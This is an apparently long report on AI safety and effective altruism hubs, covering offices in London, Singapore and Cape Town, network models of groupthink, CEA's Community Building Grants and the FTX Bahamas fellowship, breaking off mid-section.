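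At the elasticity of 0.143 that Wiebe found in the largest clusters, one new worker makes up for only two or three diverted ones. Suppose an office has 20 users, of whom 4 are new to the field and 16 would otherwise have gone to the hub. At the lower elasticity, the field gains the equivalent of 3.4 hub workers and loses 2.3, so the office is worth having if it is cheap enough. At 0.143, the field gains 2.9 and loses 4.5, so the office does harm even if it costs nothing. An office that served mostly people who couldn't move would be a clear net gain at either elasticity.

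These sums treat all workers as equally able and all jobs as equally dependent on the hub. A researcher whose work requires regular contact with staff at OpenAI or Anthropic would lose far more by staying away. The formula also leaves out people who use an office for two years and then move. Under the plan to send out founders, one mark of success is that at least five people from each new city win places in further programmes or get AI safety jobs, and some of those positions will be in London or Berkeley. An office can therefore add people to the field by preparing them to move away, if they are able to.

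### What offices in London, Singapore and Cape Town have done

London has the longest record. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened its shared office in September 2023, according to *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*. Its early residents included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. It also housed the ARENA training programme and the London extension of MATS. LISA later added the research programmes LASR, PIBBSS and Pivotal, and it has hosted individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. On the fundraising site Manifund, LISA said it aimed to make its members more productive and to help people who had worked there get important jobs.

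LISA is good evidence that a second city can fill an office with serious organisations, but weak evidence about people who can't move, because London is itself an expensive hub and many trainees have to travel there. It may mainly improve access for Europeans, and for others who can work in Britain but not in the United States. Some organisations have since opened their own space. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, reported trying shared desks and networking events at a new London office in 2025. That year, people from its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Senate. GovAI still planned a larger presence in Washington for 2026, presumably because advising American officials is hard from London.

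The Singapore AI Safety Hub's office began with people who were already in the field. The hub recorded 112 people at its launch party, where members gave short talks about their work for organisations such as Truthful AI, FAR.AI and Apart Research. Those members had jobs before the office existed, so its first effect was to bring them together. The attendance suggests wider interest, but attending a party takes much less commitment than changing careers.

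The first Singapore AI Safety Fellowship ran from 21 September to 4 December 2026. It invited researchers with strong technical records and required them to live in Singapore throughout. For someone with small children, eleven weeks in Singapore may be as impossible as a job in Berkeley. The fellowship could still widen access for people in Asia who find Singapore closer and easier to enter than the United States.

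The clearest example of an organisation reaching people far from any hub is AI Safety South Africa, based in Cape Town, in a middle-income country. It has run at least two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The same page lists among the successes of the fellowship's team a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a MATS fellow, and people who published papers at the large AI conferences AAAI and NeurIPS. One member of the team also led a group of four that completed four paid tasks for the UK AI Security Institute, which shows that people can sometimes work for an organisation in a hub without moving there.

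In 2026 AI Safety South Africa ran a research fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together and avoid conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation writes in *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* that it provided money and research oversight, and that the other partners were the University of Cape Town and a research organisation called Principles of Intelligence. AI Safety South Africa's *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship Closing Showcase* lists 84 people as registered for the final event.

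Few of the roughly 200 course participants in Cape Town were likely to have moved to Berkeley otherwise, so anyone among them who now works on AI safety is probably someone the field would not otherwise have gained. However, there are only a handful of known successes. Atlanta, one of the proposal's candidate cities, has produced more, with at least 15 members of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative going into AI safety roles in a single academic year. But those members are mostly students, who can usually move, and an office in Atlanta would risk diverting some of them from a hub. The office would do the most good by reaching the city's older engineers, whom a student group seldom meets.

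## Whether separate hubs think more independently

The writer who proposed shared offices in more cities also hoped that separate communities would reduce groupthink, in which a close group agrees too early and stops looking for its own mistakes. In Berkeley, the same few hundred people are often one another's colleagues, friends and funders, so a view about which risks matter or which research is promising can spread to all of them before anyone tests it. On this argument, people in a second city would form their own views and notice what those in Berkeley had missed.

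Scientists may face the same problem. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that researchers who share data, methods and collaborators become more certain of their findings while those findings become less likely to replicate.

A close group can also protect unusual ideas. In a 2025 LessWrong post, *aog's Shortform*, aog argues that new worldviews usually grow in an "intellectual scene", whose members feel free to develop ideas that outsiders would reject at once. *The rationalist community's location problem* says the Bay Area has a culture of ambition and intellectual curiosity that is hard to find elsewhere. Living in a hub may therefore free people from the wider world's opinions while exposing them more to those of their neighbours.

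### Complaints about Berkeley

A visitor to Berkeley in February 2023 asked people there which opinions they found hard to voice. *The Seeker's Game* retells the experiences of about ten of them under invented names. One young AI safety researcher avoided asking basic questions because he feared potential mentors would think he was stupid and ignore him. Another person suspected that a friend's work at an AI company might help end civilisation, but found it too awkward to say so. A third wanted to ask whether effective altruism was doing harm. Most of his friends and colleagues belonged to the movement, and he feared they would drift away if he left it.

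The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, spoke more casually with about 30, and didn't know how typical the stories were. The questions also invited complaints. By the time of publication, the researcher who was afraid of looking stupid felt less strongly about it, and someone who had privately thought the movement's recruitment might do net harm no longer endorsed his account. The person with a friend at the AI company felt more strongly than before. Nobody asked the same questions in London or Oxford, where people also work with their friends, so the interviews can't show that Berkeley is worse than other hubs.

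*AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble*, signed "Mr. Counsel", argues that Berkeley cuts AI safety off from conservatives and classical liberals, who distrust concentrated power and might oppose an AI that ruled over voters, courts and markets. As evidence, it cites MIRI's search for a new home, in which Lyme disease got more attention than whether staff would meet people unlike themselves. It describes the final choice as Berkeley or Bellingham, though MIRI's other favourite site was near New York.

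A second hub would not necessarily resolve this complaint. If the people who moved to Boston all came from the same circle and mostly saw each other, their opinions would stay the same. An office in Washington whose staff deal with officials of both parties would probably do more to change whom people listen to.

### The contrast with London

People often describe British effective altruists as less alarmed about AI than those in the Bay Area. One attendee of the movement's 2024 London conference wrote in *Reflections 🤔 on EA & EAG following EAG London (2024)* that the people they met lacked trust in "Bay-Area EA". Many of these people thought AI safety was important but not overwhelmingly so, and almost none held extreme views about doom. Some were uneasy that so much community-building money went to AI safety.

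The participant admitted that like-minded people had probably sought each other out. A reader added that the London conference focuses more on present-day problems than the movement's other large conferences do. Berkeley and London also attract different people. A rationalist visiting London was surprised to find few rationalist gatherings in a city with an active effective altruism group. London may seem calmer because fewer people with Yudkowsky's fears live there, and someone who moved there from Berkeley might not change their mind.

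Different opinions in two cities are useful only if people in each city listen to those in the other. In several models of how opinions spread, people trust those who already agree with them, and the community divides into camps that ignore each other. If people in London stopped trusting those in the Bay Area, they would think independently of them but would be in a poor position to correct their mistakes.

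### Zollman's model

Philosophers of science have made the argument for separate groups more precise. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to ask whether scientists always gain from hearing more of each other's results.

He begins with four medical researchers, A to D, who can use an old treatment, which they understand well, or a new one, which might be better or worse. They give the new treatment a 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent chance of being better, respectively. Each uses the treatment that looks best to them, so only C and D try the new one. It is better, but by bad luck both get a disappointing result. Such a result happens 40 per cent of the time if the new treatment is better and 60 per cent if it is worse.

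By Bayes' rule, each such result multiplies a researcher's odds by 40/60, or two thirds. D begins with odds of 66 to 34, or 1.94. Her own result lowers them to 1.29, and C's lowers them to 0.86, a 46 per cent chance. The table shows the chance each researcher assigns to the new treatment.

| Researcher | At the start | After hearing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
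| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If the four share their results, all of them return to the old treatment, so nobody collects more data on the new one and they never learn that it was better. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If D hears nothing from C, she tries the new treatment again, and a good result would bring her confidence in it back to 66 per cent. Wrongly adopting a new treatment is less serious in this model, because people who use it keep collecting data that will show them it is bad.

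Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each network. Each scientist started with a random belief, tried the option that looked better, saw noisy results, and updated on their own data and their neighbours'. A run ended when everybody had gone back to the old option or everybody was almost certain that the new one was better. Scientists in a ring, who each heard only from the two next to them, found the better option more often than scientists who all heard from each other, but took much longer.

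When Zollman tried every possible network of three to six people, those with fewer links were again slower and more reliable. Four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. In this model a community is most reliable when it has just enough links to connect everyone, because a divided group could not pass a discovery from one part to the other.

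The networks Zollman favours don't look much like a pair of cities. Ten people who all talk to each other have 45 links. Splitting them into two cities of five, with everyone linked within each city and one link between the cities, leaves 21. Fewer links should help. But Zollman also found that groups did worse when a person's contacts were linked to each other, which would still be true of nearly everyone in both cities.

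### Where the advantage disappears

Zollman had set the new option's success rate at 50.1 per cent, against 50 per cent for the old one. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated his simulations with other numbers. For ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 52.5 per cent.

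The advantage of limiting communication also shrank as groups grew. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them. The connected group took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the ring. Rosenstock and her colleagues concluded that limiting communication helps only when the group is small, each batch of data is small, and the options are hard to tell apart, and that otherwise it slows the group down.

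In his survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman accepts that variety among researchers matters little when problems are easy. He also describes laboratory experiments in which groups searching for a good solution sometimes did better when their members could see less of one another's work. Philosophers are still refining network models of science, as in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026).

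AI safety may well fall inside the narrow range. The field is small and divided among many questions, and researchers can't easily tell which approach would keep a very advanced AI system under control. But the model also assumes that experiments favour the truth on average. Researchers can test whether a training method makes today's models more honest, but they can't run 1,000 trials to see whether it would prevent a catastrophe. A community that waits for more data on the second question may never get it, however its members are connected.

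Many people in the field expect very powerful AI within years, and on that timeline a slow search for the right answer could take too long. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that methods of keeping scientists' approaches varied can do harm when they delay agreement on a theory that works.

Rosenstock and her colleagues think there are better remedies than restricting communication. Some researchers can keep working on an option that looks less promising, or the whole group can demand more data before dropping an option. Either way, everyone can still use all the evidence. A funder could do the first inside Berkeley by paying a few people to pursue an unpopular approach for five years, which would cost much less than building a second hub.

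### People who stay quiet

Everyone in Zollman's model reports every result honestly, but people in Berkeley complained that they kept their doubts to themselves. The information cascade, an older model in which people see what others conclude but not why, fits Berkeley better.

Zollman's survey gives an example with a bag that holds either mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three and then announces which colour they think is more common. You are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds. Combined with your own draw, the evidence is either even or favours red, so you say "red". Everyone behind you reasons the same way, and the whole line can be wrong even if most of the marbles drawn were blue.

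People in the line can reason well and honestly and still go wrong, because they hear each other's announcements but don't see the marbles drawn. People in AI safety do something similar when they exchange estimates of the chance of catastrophe without the reasons. aog suspects this kind of copying because views on human-level AI seem "suspiciously correlated". If cascades are the problem, people need to share more of their evidence, and moving some of them to another city would not make them do that. In experiments, some people ignored the announcements and went by their own marbles, which gave useful information to everyone after them.

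### How separate the cities are

A second hub can catch the first one's errors only if it doesn't copy them. Suppose each of two hubs has a one in five chance of settling on a wrong view. If they are independent, both go wrong 4 per cent of the time. If one adopts the other's view half the time, because everyone has read the same persuasive post, both go wrong 12 per cent of the time. Copying therefore halves the protection that the second hub gives, from 16 percentage points to 8.

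AI safety researchers in Berkeley, London and Singapore read the same papers and many of the same posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. They also apply to the same few funders and travel to conferences abroad. According to figures from the London conference's app in 2024, 55 per cent of participants came from outside Britain, including 14 per cent from the United States.

The social links between cities are weaker. LessOnline, a Bay Area gathering run by Habryka's team, took place on the same weekend as the London conference. Habryka attributed the overlap mostly to coincidence and guessed that only 30 to 40 people had really wanted to attend both, though he said he could be off by a factor of two or three. People in different cities can therefore read nearly all the same things even if few of them meet. Separate hubs would then do more to weaken the pressure to fit in at parties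 than to keep a mistaken argument from spreading.

The deepest disagreements in AI safety don't divide people by city. aog describes two influential scenes. One includes MIRI, LessWrong and Conjecture, and its members think catastrophe is likely and want to pause or stop AI development. The other includes Constellation, Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, and its members look for practical safety techniques and work with AI companies. Each scene has many internal disagreements. MIRI and Constellation are both in Berkeley, and Conjecture is in London, where many people disagree with it.

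A member of Google DeepMind's safety team, which is partly in London, replied that the team had its own scene but was closest to Constellation's. Another commenter thought the team resembled the Constellation group at least as much as Anthropic's safety staff did. These are impressions from insiders, but they suggest that employers and reading habits shape people's views more than cities do.

AI safety may also be less uniform than its critics think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, concluded that the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might guess. It reported more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is an AI that takes over.

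aog praised Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, for building a scene of its own. Its members expected human-level AI to take longer than most people in AI safety did, and were more optimistic about controlling it. But one reader had once mentioned a much earlier date to someone at Epoch and felt that the reaction was closer to disgust than curiosity. Another had come to think that some additional schools of thought only muddy the waters. A separate group can be as closed as the one it was meant to correct.

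### A donor's doubts about the Bay Area

In December 2021, a donor who reviewed AI safety organisations every year explained why they mildly preferred to fund projects outside the Bay Area. The donor called the area very expensive and politically and socially dysfunctional, and thought it attracted strange people and cult-like groups, though the people doing useful AI work there seemed better than the wider community. The donor also believed that concentration was bad in general and that some funders favoured the Bay Area just because they knew it.

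A commenter replied that donors no longer had to rely on general arguments, because they could compare organisations that did similar work in different places. For example, they could compare OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind, or Open Philanthropy's research on the long-term future with that of the institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. The commenter thought people had moved between these organisations often enough to make the comparison meaningful. The commenter also said that the Bay Area had by far the world's best record of producing technology companies and was among the top five regions for scientific research.

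The reviewer doubted that so few organisations could support a statistical comparison. More importantly, they argued, a donor who has read an organisation's research learns little more from its location. Location could help only in judging qualities that are hard to observe, and a comparison couldn't measure those either. The reviewer also thought that their own past donations had favoured the Bay Area. The commenter agreed with most of this, but asked how much the reviewer expected a new organisation's work to depend on where it was based. A new organisation has no research for a donor to read, so its location might still matter.

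No one seems to have published the comparison since, and it would address only part of the argument about groupthink. It could show whether Berkeley's researchers produce more or better work than London's. To find out whether the two cities correct each other, someone would have to trace particular mistakes to see whether people in one city abandoned them sooner because of what people in the other had found.

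## How funders choose which cities to support

Donors who can't compare cities by the quality of their research need another basis for choosing between them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has faced that choice since 2018, when it launched its Community Building Grants to pay the organisers of selected city and national groups. CEA started with hardly any rules about location, then drew up a list of priority locations, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Over those eight years, which places received grants depended at least as much on who applied and how busy its staff were as on any comparison of cities.

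### The first grants

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing Effective Altruism Community Building Grants* (2018) offered between $5,000 and $100,000, mainly so that volunteer-run groups could have full-time, paid organisers. The standard full-time grant was $35,000 for a year's living costs and $10,000 for the group's expenses. Until then, the Centre and similar organisations had mostly helped people start groups or given many groups a little help. The Centre now wanted to strengthen a few promising groups, because it believed some of the larger, established ones achieved far more than average.

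The Centre had considered paying organisers before and decided against it. The movement had been too small for many groups to attract enough regulars, and the people best suited to running a group might have done more good in another job. The Centre also worried that paying a city's first organisers might prevent a better group from ever forming, because people seldom start a second group where a stable one exists. By 2018 the movement had grown and had more money, and the Centre decided to try the grants as an experiment.

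The Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) scored applications on the applicant's ability, their understanding of effective altruism and community building, and the group's potential, with equal weight on each. The person therefore counted for twice as much as the group. For example, an organiser in Austin with scores of 9, 9 and 4 would have had a higher total than one in Oxford with 6, 6 and 9, though the Centre did not decide by the total alone. It made 22 offers that year, worth $623,000, more than it had planned because the applicants were better than it expected.

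The Centre judged the results by members' careers. In the first year it counted members who reached the interview stage for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas. It planned to count members who went to work in those areas after that. Many of these jobs are in hubs, so a group could do well on this measure by sending its best members away.

None of the first grants paid for an organiser in the Bay Area, which surprised several people who commented on the Centre for Effective Altruism's update. One of them had applied to do the job in Berkeley and said the Centre had rejected the application for lack of data. The Centre later gave this applicant $14,000 towards the rent of a community space. Another commenter was not surprised, because organisations in Berkeley already did much of what paid organisers do elsewhere. Someone there who wanted to discuss AI safety, for example,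 could contact MIRI. If that is right, a paid organiser adds least in the cities with the most effective altruists. Three years later, the Centre chose its priority locations on nearly the opposite principle.

### Fewer grants, and who applied for them

The Centre soon became almost the only source of salaries for local organisers. According to Glass's *Update on CEA's group support and EA Community Building Grants*, two other bodies that had supported them directly, the Local Effective Altruism Network and the Effective Altruism Foundation, turned to other priorities. At about the same time, the Centre began to make fewer new grants. In *EA Community Building Grants* (October 2019), it replaced fixed rounds with rolling applications, raised its standard for new groups, and expected to offer them only $50,000 to $100,000 in the rest of the year. It said the value of its grants had varied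 a great deal and it wanted to concentrate on the best opportunities. It also had less money than it had hoped for, and its staff wanted more time to help the groups they already funded.

One reader asked the Centre for Effective Altruism why it was narrowing its choices so early, when a young international movement could learn a lot by trying many places. Harri Besceli, who ran the programme, replied that making fewer grants would leave more time to test other ways of supporting organisers. The reader also feared that other donors would assume the Centre had already found all the good local groups, and so would stay away from them. If donors do think that way, a group the Centre turns down is also less likely to get money from them.

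In late 2019 an anonymous critic calculated that European groups had received 89.5 per cent of the paid staff time funded by the grants. Geneva alone had received 15.3 per cent, more than all the groups outside Europe combined. Europe had about half of the world's effective altruism groups and 62 per cent of their participants, so its share of the funding was much larger than the size of its communities could explain. The critic blamed overlapping social networks. The programme's staff worked in Oxford, had advertised the first round in only two places, and had invited European organisers to a retreat soon afterwards.

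The Centre's managing director replied that the programme had accepted 80 per cent of applications from Britain and from the United States outside the Bay Area, 60 per cent from the rest of Europe, 65 to 70 per cent from elsewhere, and 50 per cent from the Bay Area. European groups had received more funding mostly because they applied more often and asked for more money, as many were national groups with several staff. Personal contact may still have mattered. Besceli had already spoken to about half the applicants, and the Centre had accepted 70 per cent of those against 50 per cent of the others. The Centre suggested that people who had talked to him knew better whether the job suited them. Both this and the critic's explanation are plausible, and there were too few applications to distinguish between them.

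Another commenter thought this was normal, since venture capitalists also find companies through people they know, and capable founders find a way to meet them. Someone replied that a company can move to the investors' city, but a local group can't move. A third commenter suggested that the Centre give each national organisation a budget to distribute, because these organisations would know their own cities better than anyone in Oxford.

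### The list of priority locations

The Centre for Effective Altruism stopped taking new applications in August 2020 to improve the programme. It expected to reopen them in about January 2021 but did not. In May 2021 it announced that it would pay organisers only in 16 cities and countries and at 17 universities.

The Centre chose cities and countries on two grounds. The first was having the largest numbers of highly engaged effective altruists, which it estimated from the EA Survey, attendance at online events and other sources. Sixteen places qualified this way. The second was promise for growing the movement globally. After a preliminary analysis, the Centre was confident only of India on this ground, and it put off a fuller analysis until it had organisers in the other 16 places. It chose the universities mainly for their record of producing very influential people, such as Nobel laureates,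 politicians and major philanthropists. Thirteen were American, three were British, and one was the University of Hong Kong.

The table compares the 2021 list with the places where the Centre later funded groups. A blank does not necessarily mean that the Centre rejected a group, since the group may have found other funding or lost its organiser.

| Place | On the 2021 list | Group funded, September 2023 | Group funded, 2026 |
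|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York, Washington DC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Czech Republic | Yes | Yes | |
| London, Oxford | Yes | Through a UK group | |
| Berlin | Yes | Through the German group | Through the German group |
| Boston, San Francisco Bay Area | Yes | | |
| India | Expected later | Yes | AI Safety India |
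| Israel | | Yes | Yes |

The Centre said it kept the list short mainly because staff time was limited. It had found strong organisers in 2020 through open hiring rounds in New York and at Cambridge University, but each round took a lot of work, and Besceli, who ran the programme alone, was leaving. It also wanted to try closer support, with regular group and individual calls, in a few places before offering it more widely.

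Groups elsewhere could apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which gives grants to projects that support the movement as a whole. The fund would use roughly the same criteria and usually ask the Centre's opinion, but decide for itself. Groups that already had a grant but were not on the list kept it until it ran out. Every group could still get advice from the Centre, and money for costs such as events and books.

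A reader objected that groups with many engaged members must already have had capable organisers to have grown so large. The reader saw no reason to think that Austin or Warsaw had much less potential than Stockholm or Prague, and suggested that the Centre help places such as Seattle, Moscow and Copenhagen. The Centre agreed about Austin and Warsaw. It explained that, apart from India, it had picked places for the people already there, not for their potential, and that about half of them had no paid organiser. This is a reasonable defence, since a large community without a paid organiser may have a lot to gain from one. But by this account, the list ranked places by size and did not estimate what an organiser would add in each.

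Another reader asked why the Centre didn't hire more staff and fund more groups. The Centre answered that full-time organising was still a new kind of work, and that finding a good model in a few places would let it expand faster later.

### How the list came to be closed

The expansion did not happen. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) handed the funding of university groups to Open Philanthropy in April 2022, according to the EA Forum's *EA Community Building Grants*. By September 2023 CEA was funding 14 city and national groups and one online group, and it now considers only renewals, according to a note on its page *How to join the program*. CEA's *What is it like working on a community building grant?* tells organisers who ask whether their city can join that CEA lacks the capacity to review the list often.

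In March 2026 CEA announced that EA Funds, the part of CEA that runs the Infrastructure Fund, would take over evaluating the grants. CEA had also phased out most of its closer support for grantees, including regular calls and their retreat in its existing form. It had tried to write a standard handbook for city groups but had given up, because the best groups did different things and depended on who led them. It had also concluded that most of the programme's value came from the money. Some grantees had wanted more guidance, and CEA expected that ending the closer support would make good organisers somewhat harder to recruit and keep.

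The Centre had narrowed the programme in 2021 largely to offer closer support and to learn from it. Five years later the support had mostly ended and the search for a model had failed, yet the programme stayed closed to other cities. EA Funds has explained that the new head of the Infrastructure Fund will also run these grants, so one person could compare a group in Warsaw with one in Oslo. But the two budgets remain separate, so the Warsaw group can't receive money set aside for the older grantees, even if it is better.

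There is little funding for everyone else. *Marginal funding at EAIF* (Besceli, 2025) reports that the Infrastructure Fund gave $375,700 to effective altruism groups in 2024, about a quarter of its grants. That would pay for about eight full-time organisers worldwide at the 2018 rate of $45,000 each, and salaries have risen since. The fund expected to double its total giving in 2025 and give a similar share to groups.

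### Scoring a city

Funders could use a broader measure than the Centre's simple count of engaged members. In March 2022 a group of effective altruists, two of them from Tübingen in Germany, proposed nine criteria for choosing a hub, in rough order of importance. The first was local culture, meaning like-minded people nearby and a city that welcomes them. The second was living costs and general quality of life, followed by company law, nearness to important governments, the research environment, visas, time zone, language, and the risk of a war between great powers.

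They applied these criteria loosely to 21 candidates, some of them pairs or groups of cities. The candidates included the Bay Area, London, Berlin, Lisbon, Tel Aviv, Singapore, Lagos and Tübingen. They thought that the movement neglected Asia, where more than half of humanity lives, and that Boston might become the centre of work on biosecurity. They did not score the candidates, and admitted that they could hardly judge conditions in Mexico City and São Paulo from outside.

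Washington and Canada, two candidates on the Centre's 2021 list, can show how such a method works. The scores below, out of ten, are rough illustrations.

| Criterion | Washington | Toronto | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and community | 8 | 4 | Washington has many highly engaged effective altruists |
| Living costs and quality of life | 5 | 6 | Both are expensive |
| Company law | 7 | 6 | Founders can set up companies and charities easily in both |
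| Government | 10 | 3 | Washington has the US government and its think tanks |
| Research | 5 | 9 | Toronto is one of the best places for AI research |
| Visas | 2 | 9 | Canada admits skilled workers much more easily |
| Time zone | 8 | 8 | Both overlap with London and the Bay Area |
| Language | 10 | 10 | People work in English in both |
| War risk | 2 | 6 | Washington is a likelier target |

Toronto wins narrowly if every criterion counts equally, but not under some other reasonable weightings.

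| Weighting | Washington | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| All nine criteria equal | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| From 9 for culture down to 1 for war risk | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Government counts triple | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Research and visas each count triple | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Giving government a little over one and a half times the weight of each other criterion is enough to make a funder prefer Washington. A policy institute and a laboratory that hires worldwide could therefore agree on every score and still choose different cities. This makes a single ranking of hubs nearly useless, though the exercise forces a funder to state what it wants a hub for.

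A high average can also hide a visa rule that keeps out the person a funder wants to hire, and the city's strengths can't make up for that. None of the nine criteria measures how much difference a grant would make. The group from 2022 had also asked which places the community neglected, but on these criteria a neglected city loses points on culture because few like-minded people live there yet.

### What paid organisers achieve

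There is little good evidence on how much a paid organiser adds, which a funder needs to know to judge what a grant would change. When the Centre reviewed its first grants in 2019, it compared each group's results with its own criteria, not with the results of other groups, including those without paid staff. *Red Teaming CEA's Community Building Work*, an anonymous critique from 2022, argued that the Centre had rarely published evaluations of its programmes, and that it had promised one for these grants but then prioritised other work. A reader pointed out that people who could evaluate such programmes well are usually also qualified to make grants, and do that instead.

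The Centre says that its grantees have helped hundreds of people take next steps and have started new organisations. Jentzen (2026) gives two Swiss examples in *Regional EA groups should incubate more*. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance spent a few years as a working group of EA Geneva before it became an independent think tank there. Pivotal Research began as a Swiss programme on existential risk and now runs a fellowship in London. By 2019, Geneva had received more paid staff time than any other group, so the Simon Institute may be partly a result of those grants, but nobody knows what its founders would have done without them. Pivotal's move suggests that money for organisers in one country can strengthen a hub in another.

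Jentzen, who works full-time for EA Switzerland, estimates that roughly 25 effective altruism groups now have paid organisers, equivalent to 40 to 50 full-time staff in total. In 2018 the Centre had imagined reaching 50 within a few years. Jentzen describes the work as poorly paid, dependent on yearly grants and hard to get funding for. In *Running a professional engine on hobbyist fuel*, from March 2026, another organiser complained that organisers get training but lack the financial runway, feedback and stability to do the job properly.

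### Who pays for groups and offices now

Much of this money originally comes from one funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It was already supporting the Centre's grants in 2019, when Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)* (2019) recorded $1,755,921 for the programme and the Centre's general costs. It still pays for the grants that EA Funds is taking over. According to Jentzen, it also began funding some effective altruism groups directly in summer 2026, through a programme that helps people into effective careers. It explicitly did not intend that money for general community building.

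It has been much more generous to AI safety. In 2025 it supported the shared office in London, and Kairos (2026) has announced $50 million from it over two years. Kairos mostly supports student groups and training programmes, but now plans to pay regional organisers who would each serve several groups. Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after joining its programmes, and believes it was the main influence on a large share of them. This result is better documented than any from city groups, though Kairos did the counting itself and most of the people were probably free to move.

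Kairos lets its staff work remotely but pays more in the hubs. Base salaries for its senior posts range from $140,000 to $195,000, and up to $270,000 in the Bay Area. Donations to Kairos therefore help pay Bay Area rents even when the work serves students elsewhere.

Other donors could support city offices too. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give away $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 to $40 million, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, though neither sum is specifically for groups or offices. Staff may be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* tells applicants that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. That would be 300 grants of $100,000, more than one every working day. A grantmaker with such a target will find it easier to give $50 million to Kairos than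 to study whether Denver needs an office. Kairos then has to decide which cities its organisers serve. A lack of staff led the Centre to shorten its list in 2021, and it now pushes a much richer funder towards a few large grants.

### Why funded places look like good choices

When a funder supports places because they are already strong, its decision tends to look right afterwards whether or not it was. Suppose two cities have 50 and 40 highly engaged members, and a city grows by 20 per cent a year with a paid organiser and 5 per cent with volunteers. If the funder pays for an organiser in the larger city, after five years that city has 124 members and the other has 51. If it pays for one in the smaller city instead, that city has 100 and the other has 64. Either way, the city it picked ends up with the stronger community.

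Supporting the larger city is better in this example, because the two cities end up with 175 members between them instead of 163. But this assumes that an organiser has the same effect in both. If an organiser raised growth in the smaller city to 25 per cent, because nobody there was already doing the work, supporting that city would be better, with a total of 186. The funder can't tell which case it is in from a count of engaged members. It could find out by paying for organisers in a few places just below its cut-off and comparing them with similar places that have none.

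The effect grows when other people react to the grant. People who might have started a second group may give up, as the Centre feared in 2018, and donors may assume that a city without a grant has nothing to offer. Organisers in unfunded cities have more reason to move to a hub, and if they leave, their old cities look weaker at the next review.

National groups also have to choose between concentrating and spreading, so giving them the budget would not necessarily spread the money. EA Switzerland is concentrating on Zurich, where it has opened a shared office, and spends little on Basel, Lucerne and Bern. Jentzen thinks that the most engaged members in smaller cities will eventually move to a hub for work, and that maintaining a group in a city that can't become a hub costs too much. Concentrating is probably sensible with one to three staff, but a member in Bern who sees no support for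 the local group has one more reason to leave, which makes Jentzen's prediction more likely to come true.

The Centre's own grants have not gone only to the biggest hubs. The Bay Area and Boston were on the 2021 list but had no funded group in 2023 or 2026. Six of the eleven groups on the programme in 2026 were national groups in Europe, and all six countries had qualified for the 2021 list because of how many engaged members they had.

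## The FTX-funded hub in the Bahamas

The Centre for Effective Altruism mostly paid organisers in places that already had many effective altruists. In October 2021 a much richer donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried to start a community in the Bahamas, which apparently had no effective altruists. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was making money in order to give it away, and he had become one of effective altruism's most famous supporters. FTX had moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021, citing friendlier regulation, according to *FTX broke ground on a $60M Bahamas headquarters in April* (Schwartz, 2022). A month later its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, invited effective altruists to join it there.

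### The offer

The fellowship aimed to support people doing exciting work and to "kickstart an EA community in the Bahamas", according to FTX Foundation's *FTX EA Fellowships* (2021). The foundation would pay for travel, a shared office and up to six months' housing, and give each fellow a $10,000 stipend. It planned to take 10 to 25 people in the first round. Fellows needed to already have a job or project in effective altruism that they could do from the Bahamas, so most would keep their employers when they moved.

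Applications closed on 15 November, and the foundation planned to house the first fellows from January, less than three months after the announcement. MIRI had spent hundreds of hours that same year looking for a new location but had not moved.

Caroline Ellison, who helped run Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, answered questions under the announcement. She thought the fellowship might suit doctoral students, organisers of local groups who wanted to work together in person for a while, and founders who needed a break from their routines. She later said there were more and better applications than she had expected. The foundation also had a form for people who didn't need a fellowship but might like to spend time in the Bahamas.

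### Reasons for the Bahamas, and doubts

Asked why effective altruists should gather in the Bahamas, Ellison first said that FTX was there because the government had written comprehensive rules for cryptocurrency before almost any other. She added that the country was small, so effective altruists could become "a somewhat influential force" if many of them moved there. She also cited easy travel to the United States, low taxes and beaches. She admitted that housing was expensive, crime was high and public transport was poor, as in the Bay Area.

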